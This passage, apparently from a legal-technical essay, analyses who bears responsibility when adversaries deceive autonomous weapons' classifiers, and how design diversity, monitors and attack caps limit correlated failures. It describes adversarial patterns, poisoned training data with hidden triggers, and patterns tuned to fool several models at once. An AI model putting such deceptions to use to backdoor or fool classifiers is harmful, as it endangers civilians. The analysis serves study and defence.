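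Reducing a weapon's accuracy is harder to classify. An adversary who has no idea where the deployer will use the weapon can't foresee the effects of its errors. But if the adversary makes the guns that protect convoys err only in towns, it can expect them to shoot townspeople.

When a deception is an attack, the main duty of precaution passes to the adversary. The deployer must still monitor its weapons, intervene if they endanger civilians unexpectedly, and make them resistant to known tricks. When a deception isn't an attack, the deployer keeps all the duties of an attacker. The adversary then has only looser duties, though Kwik thinks these still forbid a trick that will obviously make a weapon go on a rampage in a crowded street.

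### The dispute over foreseen harm

The Oslo Manual, an unofficial expert study from 2020, says that a hacker who takes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its use. Responsibility also passes to an adversary who interferes without taking full control, if they choose what the weapon will hit or intend it to fire on civilians or indiscriminately. If they only foresee that it will fire indiscriminately, the manual seems to leave the duties of an attacker with the deployer.

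Kwik would transfer the deployer's duties to the adversary in that case too, because even a careful deployer often can't detect a deceptive pattern until the weapon reacts to it. Until then, only the adversary knows about the danger, so the deployer can't carry out those duties.

Boothby has argued that an adversary who knocks a weapon off course without choosing a new target for it has made a "parry" rather than an attack. In *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026), he still finds it hard to call mere deflection a violent act, but he sees a strong case that someone who takes full control of a missile and kills with it counts as the attacker. He expects many cases between these extremes to be difficult.

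In *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026), Maxime Nijs, a legal researcher at Ghent University, imagines a state that jams the satellite navigation of drones flying toward its military headquarters. One of them veers into an apartment building and kills several people. Nijs considers the jamming itself an attack because the state could expect some of the drones to crash. The state aimed only at the drones, so the deaths are incidental harm, which it had to weigh against the benefit of stopping them. If ordinary air defenses were available and would have endangered fewer people, the state may have had to use those instead.

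This is better for civilians than Boothby's view because it requires someone who knows about the interference to consider them. But it less clearly fits the words "against the adversary" in Article 49. Jamming at least destroys enemy drones, but the enemy may lose only a missile to a decoy, while the people who die are the deceiver's own citizens. A court that read the article literally could decide that placing the decoy was not an attack.

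### A decoy tank beside a farmhouse

Suppose soldiers inflate a rubber tank ten meters from a farmhouse where a family lives. An enemy drone classifies the decoy as a real tank and attacks it, and the explosion kills the family.

The soldiers knew about the family and knew that enemy drones were hunting tanks. They only wanted the enemy to waste a missile, but they could easily foresee the deaths, so under Kwik's model they carried out an attack. They also failed to take feasible precautions, because putting the decoy in an empty field would have wasted the missile just as well and prevented the deaths.

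If a court didn't consider the decoy an attack, Article 58 would become more important. It requires each side, as far as feasible, to move civilians under its control away from military objectives, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and to take other necessary precautions against the dangers of military operations. That last duty surely includes not luring missiles toward a family's home, even if, as the soldiers might argue, a rubber tank isn't a military objective and one farmhouse isn't a densely populated area.

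The deployer didn't know the tank was fake, but the decoy didn't hide the house near it. Even with a real tank, the deployer would have had to weigh the lives of anyone inside the house against the value of destroying the tank. If its drone couldn't recognize a house, or ignored houses near its targets, the deployer shares responsibility for the deaths, as it would have if the tank had been real. If it did take the house into account, and a real tank would have justified the risk, its only mistake was to take the decoy for a real tank, and nearly all the blame falls on the soldiers who put the decoy there.

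### Shopping bags that register as rifles

In an occupied town, the occupier's enemy gives away shopping bags at the market. People see a floral print, but the occupier's autonomous guns classify the bags as rifles. The guns kill four shoppers in the first ten seconds. Nobody switches them off for 20 minutes, and by then 30 people are dead.

The adversary knew what the bags would do and intended it, so giving them away was an attack on civilians, as was handing out the turtle figurines. In Kwik's example, the adversary uses the bags to draw fire away from its soldiers and toward the shoppers. Wanting to protect its soldiers wouldn't excuse the adversary, because its plan works only if the guns fire on civilians.

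The occupier knew nothing about the print and probably couldn't have found it by testing. Kwik holds a deployer responsible only for deceptions it could have foreseen and identified. But in 2017 researchers got a classifier to label a turtle a rifle, so the occupier could have foreseen a trick of this general kind. It could have required a person to approve each shot near the market, or programmed the guns to stop after firing on someone who hadn't fired first. It might not have been able to prevent the first four deaths, but someone watching the guns could have prevented most of the other 26. The adversary is responsible for all 30 deaths, and the occupier is also responsible for those it could have prevented.

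### Soldiers who register as civilians

Ten soldiers walk down a village street wearing patches that make an enemy's autonomous gun classify them as civilians. They start shooting at the camp the gun protects. The gun's sensors trace the shots to the street, and its software selects the person there with the highest "soldier" score. The soldiers each score 0.05 and a farmer carrying a hoe scores 0.40, so the gun kills the farmer.

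In Kwik's table, the patches would count as a false negative, which usually isn't an attack because it makes the weapon less violent. But here the gun still fires and hits someone else. If the soldiers could foresee this, the reasoning behind Kwik's model implies that using the patches was an attack, however the table classifies them. The soldiers may not have known, though, since an adversary often can't see which label the weapon produces. They would have known more if they had captured one of the guns or if one had killed a bystander in an earlier raid.

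The adversary's fighters chose to fight from a street with villagers in it, whatever they knew about the weapon's software. If they picked the street because the villagers gave them cover, they violated the ban on human shields in Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I. They may also have committed perfidy by killing while posing as civilians.

The deployer could have prevented the farmer's death more easily than the soldiers' commanders could. A gun that always selects the most soldier-like person in view will shoot a civilian whenever it fails to recognize the soldiers. Fog or ordinary camouflage could cause the same failure, so the gun's engineers could have foreseen the danger without knowing about the patches. If they had set a fixed threshold of 0.90, the gun would not have fired, although the soldiers would then have escaped. The deployer therefore bears much of the responsibility,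 even if the soldiers violated the law.

### Poisoned data that takes effect months later

Suppose that in January an agent bribes a contractor to alter the pictures that an enemy army will use to train its drones, and the army puts the drones into service in June. If the drones then kill civilians, responsibility depends largely on how the altered pictures affected the drones.

Suppose the poisoning raises every vehicle's score for "military", so that the drones wrongly attack 5 in 1,000 civilian vehicles instead of 1 in 1,000. Kwik doubts that the poisoning in a similar case is an attack. In January the agent doesn't know where or when the army will use the drones, so he can't be expected to weigh the harm to civilians, though he may still have violated the duty of constant care. The army has five months to find the problem. A test on 3,000 civilian vehicles would produce about 15 errors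 instead of 3, which a careful engineer would investigate.

This is a good reason to give the army the duty of precaution, but it doesn't excuse the agent. If the drones encounter 20,000 civilian vehicles over the summer, he will have caused about 80 additional wrongful attacks. Like the commander who accepted a known risk of attacking some minibus, he can be to blame even if he can't name any of the victims.

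Now suppose the altered pictures train the drones to respond to a hidden trigger, a mark that makes them classify any vehicle bearing it as a rocket launcher. In June, another agent paints the mark on a bus. Kwik thinks a trigger is the deception most likely to count as an attack, because the adversary chooses the time, the place and the victims. The army's tests in the spring would not have revealed the trigger. The army would bear little or no blame for the strike on the bus if it had taken all reasonable steps to secure its data, but it would share the responsibility if it had trained the drones on pictures of unknown origin.

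In the Lieber Institute's article on the turtle figurines, Kwik acknowledges that some deceptions are too unpredictable for his model. An adversary might insert a fake drone into a swarm whose members coordinate by exchanging messages, and neither side could predict what the swarm would do. The model is also hard to apply to decision-support systems. If an adversary corrupts the software's advice and an officer follows it, responsibility depends partly on whether the officer's trust in the advice was reasonable.

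### Whether one side's violation releases the other

Under Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I, a violation by one side doesn't release the other from its duties toward civilians, including the precautions in Article 57. A party that deploys an autonomous weapon must therefore keep trying to spare civilians even if its enemy is deliberately endangering them.

Lawyers have worked through the same problem with human shields. Bouchié de Belle argues in *Chained to cannons or wearing targets on their T-shirts* that an attacker keeps all its obligations when the enemy uses human shields. In her view, the shields remain civilians even if they volunteered. An attacker that wants to destroy a cannon with ten villagers tied to it must count all ten when deciding whether the harm would be excessive. Kwik notes that the attacker can't justify a disproportionate attack by shifting responsibility for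 the deaths to the army that tied the villagers there.

Deception can also make a weapon detect civilians where there are none. Kwik imagines a pattern that makes a drone detect dozens of civilians on the roof of a military compound and call off its attack. His first instinct is that this isn't human shielding, because no real civilian is in danger, and he compares it to spreading a false rumor that people are living next to an arms depot. He accepts, however, that there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

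Nijs holds the deployer less responsible than the rule on shields might suggest. Suppose an army launches ten drones at a headquarters and expects jamming to divert three of them into a city, killing six people. Nijs thinks the army doesn't have to count those six deaths in its proportionality assessment, because the jamming is a separate attack and the jammer has to count them. He compares them to deaths from falling debris when air defenses shoot a drone down. The army does have to account for only seven drones arriving, which makes its attack less valuable and so justifies less harm to civilians near the headquarters. It must also take feasible steps to make its drones resistant to jamming, such as adding a second navigation system, and failing to do so might make its attack indiscriminate.

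The comparison with debris is less convincing for a fooled classifier. Air defenses can destroy even a well-built drone, but a deceptive pattern works only because the classifier has a weakness, which the deployer may have known about and accepted. If the deployer has good evidence that enemy patterns will cause its guns to kill about six shoppers, it seems wrong to count villagers tied to a cannon but not those shoppers. In both cases the enemy has put civilians in the path of the deployer's fire. The main difference is that the deployer can usually see the villagers but not the pattern, and this excuses it only from counting deaths it couldn't have anticipated.

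### Whether the deceiver's guilt reduces the deployer's

Some would say that only the adversary who gave away the bags is to blame for the shoppers' deaths. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that if one person creates a situation and a second means to exploit it, the second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the causal link between the first person and the harm. If I leave a ladder in my garden and a murderer uses it to reach my neighbor's window and kill her, only the murderer caused her death. On this view, the occupier left a dangerous machine near a market, but the adversary killed the shoppers by tricking it into attacking them.

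The link doesn't break so easily when the first person's job was to guard against such an act. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped at night from officers who were supposed to be supervising them, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, even though the offenders acted deliberately, because such damage was likely if the officers were careless.

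Kwik describes the view that if an autonomous weapon is so easy to fool, the deployer "should not have fielded it in the first place". Similarly, a manufacturer that sells a lock anyone can open with a paper clip shares the blame for a burglary. Deception in war is at least as predictable as burglary, because every deployer knows that its enemy will look for weaknesses.

Deployers should not have to withdraw every weapon that an enemy could fool, because an adversary could then get rid of a weapon by tricking it into killing enough civilians. That is the adversary's aim in Kwik's story of the turtle figurines. Any weapon or soldier can be deceived, so the deployer's responsibility should depend on whether it took reasonable precautions and whether it had a safer way to do the same job.

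Both parties can be fully responsible, because blame isn't a fixed quantity that they must divide. Suppose a landlord locks the fire exits of an apartment building to keep out thieves, and an arsonist then burns it down, killing 12 tenants. The arsonist is a murderer regardless of what the landlord did, and the landlord would have been just as grossly negligent if a faulty wire had started the fire. In the same way, the adversary with the shopping bags is guilty of murdering civilians, and the occupier is to blame for leaving its guns unwatched beside a market. The adversary's wrong is much worse, but neither wrong excuses the other.

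A state is responsible for its wrongful acts even when they involve AI (Alternatives Humanitaires, 2026), so neither the state that deployed the weapon nor the state that tricked it can blame the software. The victims' families might reasonably claim full compensation from either state and leave the two to divide the cost between themselves. Otherwise, each state could delay payment by insisting that the other was mostly at fault.

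The law of war gives both sides the same duties toward civilians, so a state that is defending itself would still violate the law by giving shoppers the bags. The aggressor may well be to blame for all the deaths that its war causes, and people sometimes assign blame on that basis. When a Ukrainian air defense missile fell in Poland in 2022, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said that this was not Ukraine's fault and that Russia was responsible, according to *Drones Over Europe* (Van Benthem and Schmitt, 2026).

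### Proving that a deception took place

After the guns kill the shoppers, the occupier has a reason to claim that its enemy tricked the guns, while the enemy has a reason to blame a malfunction. Kwik notes that an adversary can quickly remove the pattern that tricked a weapon, and that probably only the deployer can analyze what went wrong with its weapon.

Investigators who recover some of the bags could test them on a copy of the classifier, alongside plain bags of the same shape. If the classifier labels only the printed bags as rifles, the print caused the shooting. But it might be an ordinary print that happens to fool this classifier, which would make the shooting an alien error rather than a deception. To tell which it was, the investigators could photograph a bag from a hundred angles. An accidental resemblance will probably disappear as the camera moves, whereas a pattern designed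 to fool the classifier should keep working, as the turtle's did.

Even a clearly designed pattern doesn't show who made it or why. The vendor may have thought he was handing out ordinary bags, and the designer may have been aiming at some other weapon. Kwik suggests inferring the adversary's intent from how the deception works. An adversary who uses a hidden trigger has so much control over the time and place that they almost certainly wanted the result. A flaw that makes a weapon less accurate everywhere is much weaker evidence of intent.

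Drone crashes in the Baltic states show how difficult it can be to assign responsibility. On May 7, 2026, three drones crossed from Russia into Latvia, and one exploded at an oil storage site, damaging empty tanks. Ukraine's foreign minister said investigations had proved that Russian electronic warfare deliberately diverted Ukrainian drones there. Schmitt and Klonowska (2026), in *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures*, consider the possibility that jamming forced a drone to rely on its onboard AI, which mistook the Latvian site for a similar-looking one in Russia. The damage would look the same in either case. If the foreign minister is right, Russia chose where the drones went. If the AI mistook the site, Russia caused the diversion without choosing the target, and a Ukrainian classifier made the final error.

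The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, thinks claims that Russia systematically takes over drones and redirects them into NATO territory are probably exaggerated, and that disrupted navigation is a more plausible explanation in most cases. Politics also affects what each government says. Atlantic Council's *How Russia exploits drone incursions in the Baltics* (2026) argues that Moscow uses the incidents to make Ukraine's drone campaign politically damaging for Ukraine's supporters.

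It may be easier to prove that Russia could foresee the crashes than that it intended them. Ukrainian drones had already come down in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia in March, probably because of Russian electronic warfare, and one had hit a power plant's chimney, according to OSW's *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026). Schmitt and Klonowska conclude that by May the Russian operators must at least have known the risk. The Baltic states are not parties to the war, so the law on neutral states applies rather than Kwik's model. The same reasoning would still help to apply his test, because an adversary might plausibly deny knowing what a pattern would do the first time it killed civilians, but not after it had done so repeatedly.

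Kwik concedes that evidence of what an adversary knew will often be missing or secret. He intends his model mainly for people acting in good faith who want to know their duties before they use a deception. Investigating anyone else depends largely on the deployer's records. An automatic gun can save the image and classifier score behind every shot, and a neutral laboratory could test a copy of the classifier and publish only the results, so that the enemy doesn't learn how to design better patterns. If a deployer claims that its enemy deceived the gun but refuses to hand over these records, investigators could reasonably attribute the deaths to the deployer's own error.

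## Whether using different models prevents shared errors

If an occupying army runs the same classifier on all its guns, every gun in the country could misclassify the same shopping bag. The army could reduce this risk through design diversity, which means using separately built models so that they do not all fail on the same input. How much this helps depends on how the army combines the models and whether they fail on different inputs.

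### Voting models and mixed fleets

An army with three models can install all three in every weapon and let the weapon attack only if at least two of them output "tank". If each model misidentifies 1 in 100 civilian trucks as tanks, and their errors are independent, at least two models will misidentify the same truck in only about 3 in 10,000 cases. But every weapon still carries the same three models, so any weapon in the fleet could attack a truck that two of them misidentify.

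The army can instead give different weapons different models. Such a mixed fleet makes as many errors on average, because each weapon still relies on one model, but fewer weapons fail together. Take the earlier example of drones that encounter 1,000 civilians and have a 1 percent chance of sharing a flaw that makes them kill everyone. Suppose the army uses ten models, each on a tenth of the drones and each with its own independent 1 percent chance of such a flaw:

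| | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrongful deaths | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that anyone dies | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance that more than 100 die | 1% | 0.4% |
| Chance that all 1,000 die | 1% | practically zero |

The mixed fleet nearly eliminates the risk of the largest massacre but makes a smaller one almost ten times as likely. Someone who counts only expected deaths would see little benefit in this trade-off.

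### Why separately built programs fail together

Both remedies work best if the models fail independently. Engineers assumed that ordinary programs would fail independently when they began having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority answer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why the programs can fail together even if the teams never communicate.

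Let θ(x) (theta) be the chance that an independently built version fails on input *x*. Some inputs are harder than others, so θ varies. On any one input, two versions both fail with probability θ(x)², because the teams worked independently. Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use, which the letter E stands for, gives:

chance that both fail = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence would predict. The second term is positive unless every input is equally hard, so keeping the teams' work independent doesn't make their failures independent.

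Suppose 2 percent of scenes are hard, perhaps because trees partly hide the vehicle. Each model fails on half of the hard scenes and none of the others, so it fails on 1 percent of all scenes. Two models both fail on a quarter of the hard scenes, or 0.5 percent of all scenes. That is fifty times the 0.01 percent expected if their failures were independent.

The table compares this case, in the third row, with others in which each model also fails 1 percent of the time:

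| Share of scenes that are hard | Chance that a model fails on a hard scene | Two models both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1.25% | 80% | 0.8% | 1.12% |

In the third row, voting does not reduce errors. In the fourth it increases them, because most models get the hard scenes wrong and outvote any that get them right. Eckhardt and Lee thought such cases unlikely for ordinary programs. In an example they considered more realistic, a vote among five versions of a program made failures about 100 times rarer. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have made failures more than 100,000 times rarer.

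A weapon could also require all three models to agree before it attacks. In the third row, all three fail on an eighth of the hard scenes, so wrongful identifications fall from 1 percent to 0.25 percent. But the weapon then won't attack a real tank if any one of the models fails to recognize it. Raising a single model's threshold also reduces wrongful identifications at the expense of missing more tanks, so engineers should compare the three models with a single model whose threshold is set so that it misses the same number of tanks.

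Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions built by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own θ, and the covariance between the two θs replaces the variance in the formula. The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, so in theory two versions can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

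For example, suppose a model that uses an ordinary camera fails on half of the 2 percent of scenes with deep shadows. A model that uses a heat camera fails on half of a different 2 percent, where the sun has heated the vehicles' roofs. Because these two sets of scenes don't overlap, the models never fail together. But if half of each model's hard scenes are also hard for the other, both fail on 0.25 percent of all scenes, 25 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The army has to test the models to find out how much their hard scenes overlap.

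### Twenty-seven versions of a missile-defense program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities each wrote a version of a small program for a hypothetical missile-defense system, working from the same specification and agreeing not to discuss the work. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether an object was a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor. Each of the 27 versions had to pass 200 trial cases before the researchers ran them all on the same million simulated cases.

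Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 127 cases. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others wrote a check for whether three points lie on a straight line but overlooked one of the possible arrangements. The programmers made these mistakes because the same parts of the problem were difficult, not because of the specification. This is broadly what Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts.

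Most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the program was short. Knight and Leveson concluded only that using several versions may improve reliability by less than the theory of independent failures predicts. Trained classifiers might share more faults than these programs did if their suppliers train them on the same pictures.

### How often models from different developers make the same mistake

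The largest recent comparisons are of language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even those with different makers and designs. An army that buys the best model from each of three suppliers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

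For a weapon, whether two models are both wrong matters more than whether they give the same wrong answer. If one takes a bus for a tank and the other takes it for a missile launcher, both weapons will attack the bus. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used software that reads language models' internal signals to measure how often two models both accept a false statement. Pairing models from different families, or product lines, lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the signals.

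Using different model families might help a weapon more than those figures suggest. Gorbett and colleagues' models made many errors, so they would often be wrong together by chance. If two models each err 1 percent of the time, nearly all of their joint errors come from correlation. Lowering that correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut their joint errors by about a quarter, from 0.37 to 0.27 percent of cases. That is a useful reduction, but independent models would err together in only 0.01 percent of cases.

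Adding more models helps less and less if all of them fail on some of the same inputs. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on open-ended math problems. Every model failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 percent, so voting among the models could not have produced the right answer to those problems. Chen's estimate of this rate, based on how often pairs of models failed together, was 2.3 percent. With just 17 such problems, the true gap between the estimated and actual rates is uncertain, but an army that measures only pairs of models could badly underestimate how often all of them fail.

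Mistakes in the answer key could make models seem to share errors when they are right. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked this in a test where small models estimated quantities. Removing the suspicious questions changed the average error by only about 5 percent, so mistakes in the key were not the main cause of the shared errors.

Vision models from different families also share errors. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) had 17 models from eight families answer questions about photographs. The correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. On the main set of questions, a vote that gave better models more weight scored 86.7 percent, compared with 86.3 percent for the best single model. On 2.5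 percent of the questions, most models were wrong and outvoted the best one.

*Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), however, reports low error correlations between vision-language models with different designs on college-level questions. Choosing the models carefully also helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) selected groups of five language models whose written answers compressed poorly together, which they used as a measure of how differently the answers were built. Majority votes in these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than votes in other groups of similar ability.

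Different models sometimes make the same error because the sensor records two different things almost identically. Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, trained ten kinds of classifier to identify types of land in an aerial image of farmland. The sensor recorded about 200 wavelengths of light for each point. The classifiers ranged from decades-old statistical methods to recent neural networks, yet in one run all ten misclassified the same 1,779 of 39,191 test points. In 83 percent of those errors, they mistook one particular type of land for another that the sensor recorded in much the same way. The study used a single image, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. But if a camera records a tank and a truck under a tarpaulin almost identically, adding a different model is unlikely to help distinguish them.

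Nobody seems to have published similar measurements for the classifiers in real weapons. An army could take these measurements by running its suppliers' models on the same pictures of civilian vehicles and counting how often they get the same picture wrong.

### Whether several models are harder to deceive

Voting offers little protection against an adversary who has a copy of every model. The adversary can adjust a pattern until it works on average across all the models, just as researchers adjusted the turtle's pattern to work on average across camera angles.

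In 2017, Warren He and colleagues tested defenses that combine several classifiers or detectors and found that an adversary who knew about the whole combination could still fool it with small changes to an image. Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 published defenses in 2020, including one that trained several models to differ from each other. These tests changed digital images, and a printed pattern that has to fool three models at once might work less well outdoors.

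An adversary who captures one weapon from a mixed fleet gets only one of the three models, and a deception designed against that model may not work against the others. If every weapon carries all three models, capturing one weapon gives the adversary all of them.

The mixed fleet's advantage also depends on what the adversary wants. To hide a tank, the adversary has to fool the model in every weapon that flies past, so variety helps the deployer. But to make some weapon fire on a crowd, the adversary needs to fool only one of the models nearby. If guns with three different models watch the market, any of the three might misclassify a shopping bag as a rifle. Variety would limit how many guns fire, but it could make a first shot more likely. If each weapon ran all three models and fired only when they agreed, the adversary would have to fool all three to make it fire on a crowd, but only one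 to hide a tank.

### What different models cost

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that writing several versions of a program used to multiply its cost, but language models have made programs much cheaper to write. For classifiers, the harder problem is getting enough training pictures. An army with a scarce collection could train three models on separate thirds of it, but each would learn from less data and probably make more errors. Training all three on the whole collection would make them more likely to share errors.

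Using several models can also raise the average error rate if the others make more errors than the best one. Suppose the best model makes 5 wrongful engagements in 1,000 and the next two make 8 and 11. A fleet that uses all three equally would average 8, so the army would accept three more wrongful engagements in every 1,000 to make a mass failure less likely.

Using different models also makes testing more expensive. An army can test every model on the same pictures, but each model and each update needs its own test flights. Showing that models seldom fail together takes much more evidence than showing that each is accurate. To be 95 percent confident that two models will both misidentify the same civilian vehicle in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, an army would need to test them on about 30,000 vehicles without a joint error. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification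 of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that for software that must almost never fail, no feasible experiment can justify assuming that different versions fail independently.

Fixing the models can also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing ordinary programs makes each version more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions. If an army retrains all its models on every picture that fooled any of them, each model should improve, but the errors that remain may overlap more.

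Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether separate versions are worthwhile. According to *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), Airbus used them in several of its airliners, but Boeing decided against them for the 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between its software engineers and the engineers who designed the rest of the system. Those conversations help to catch mistakes in the requirements, which would otherwise affect every version. Weapons could have the same problem. If an army wrongly tells all its suppliers that white pickup trucks are military targets, using several suppliers won't prevent the error.

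Using different models also makes investigations harder. An army with ten models has more flaws to find, and each causes errors less often because fewer drones have it. A flaw that would cause an error every three days in a uniform fleet would cause one about once a month if only a tenth of the drones had it. Investigators would also need to know which model was aboard a drone that destroyed itself. But if they recover the image, they can run it through the other models. If only one of the ten misidentifies the bus, that model probably has a flaw the others don't, whereas an error shared by all ten is more likely to come from the sensor or the training pictures.

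### Other ways to limit shared failures

A second type of sensor can help where a second model can't. Littlewood and colleagues note that airliners often estimate their speed or altitude with instruments that rely on different physical principles. A weapon could similarly check a camera image against radar or thermal data. But the second sensor has to help distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. If radar only confirms that there is a large metal object on the road, it can't correct a camera system that has mistaken a civilian truck for a military one.

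Different sensors can also fail together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay the data before a vehicle combines its camera, radar and laser readings. If the radar reading is half a second old, a weapon might match a tank's radar signal to a bus that has just passed the tank.

Staged release limits failures from a new model. Suppose an army installs an update on 10 of its 300 drones and flies each of them for 70 hours before updating the rest. If each drone passes a truck with a wet tarpaulin about once in 30 hours, as in the earlier example, the ten drones will attack about 23 such trucks. During the trial, the drones should therefore only record what they would have attacked. But if a flaw shows up once in 10,000 flying hours, the trial has only a 7 percent chance of revealing it, and the full fleet would then encounter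 it about every 33 hours. A trial in July would also miss errors that occur only in snow.

Automatic suspension stops a weapon when something looks wrong. Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s with a similar safeguard, which compared two separately written programs. If the programs that controlled the wing flaps on the Airbus A310 disagreed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. Both systems could respond safely to a disagreement. A drone that hunts tanks usually can too, by holding fire, but a missile-defense battery may not be able to, since holding fire can let a missile through.

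Comparing programs can't reveal an error that they share, but other warning signs might. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) proposes a monitor that flags images in which a detector has probably missed a person. It does this by comparing the detector's internal signals with those of a large general-purpose vision model. A weapon could use a monitor like this to hold fire when it may have missed civilians near its target.

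A commander can also watch how often the fleet attacks. Suppose it normally attacks two real missile launchers an hour, and the wet-tarpaulin flaw adds ten trucks an hour when it rains. If the fleet must stop after six attacks in any clock hour, and rain starts at the beginning of an hour, it will stop after about 30 minutes, having wrongly attacked about five trucks. Chance alone would also stop a fleet without the flaw in about one hour out of 60. A real enemy offensive or enough enemy decoys would stop it too. The rule also requires a radio link, or at least permission to attack that expires unless the commander renews it.

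Capping the number of attacks is cruder than using different models, but more dependable. If a group of drones may attack no more than 20 targets before a person examines the images, it can make at most 20 wrongful attacks before that review. This holds whether the cause is snow, a deceptive pattern or a flaw that every supplier's model shares, and nobody has to detect the problem first. The cap doesn't limit deaths, though, because a single target could be a full bus.

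Caps can delay attacks on real targets. Under a cap of 20, drones that have found 30 real tanks must leave ten of them alone until someone checks the images. A commander whose troops are under attack will want to raise the limit, so a more senior official should set it before the campaign and approve any change. Using different models as well makes it less likely that all 20 attacks will be wrong, but an army that has only one good model can still use a cap.
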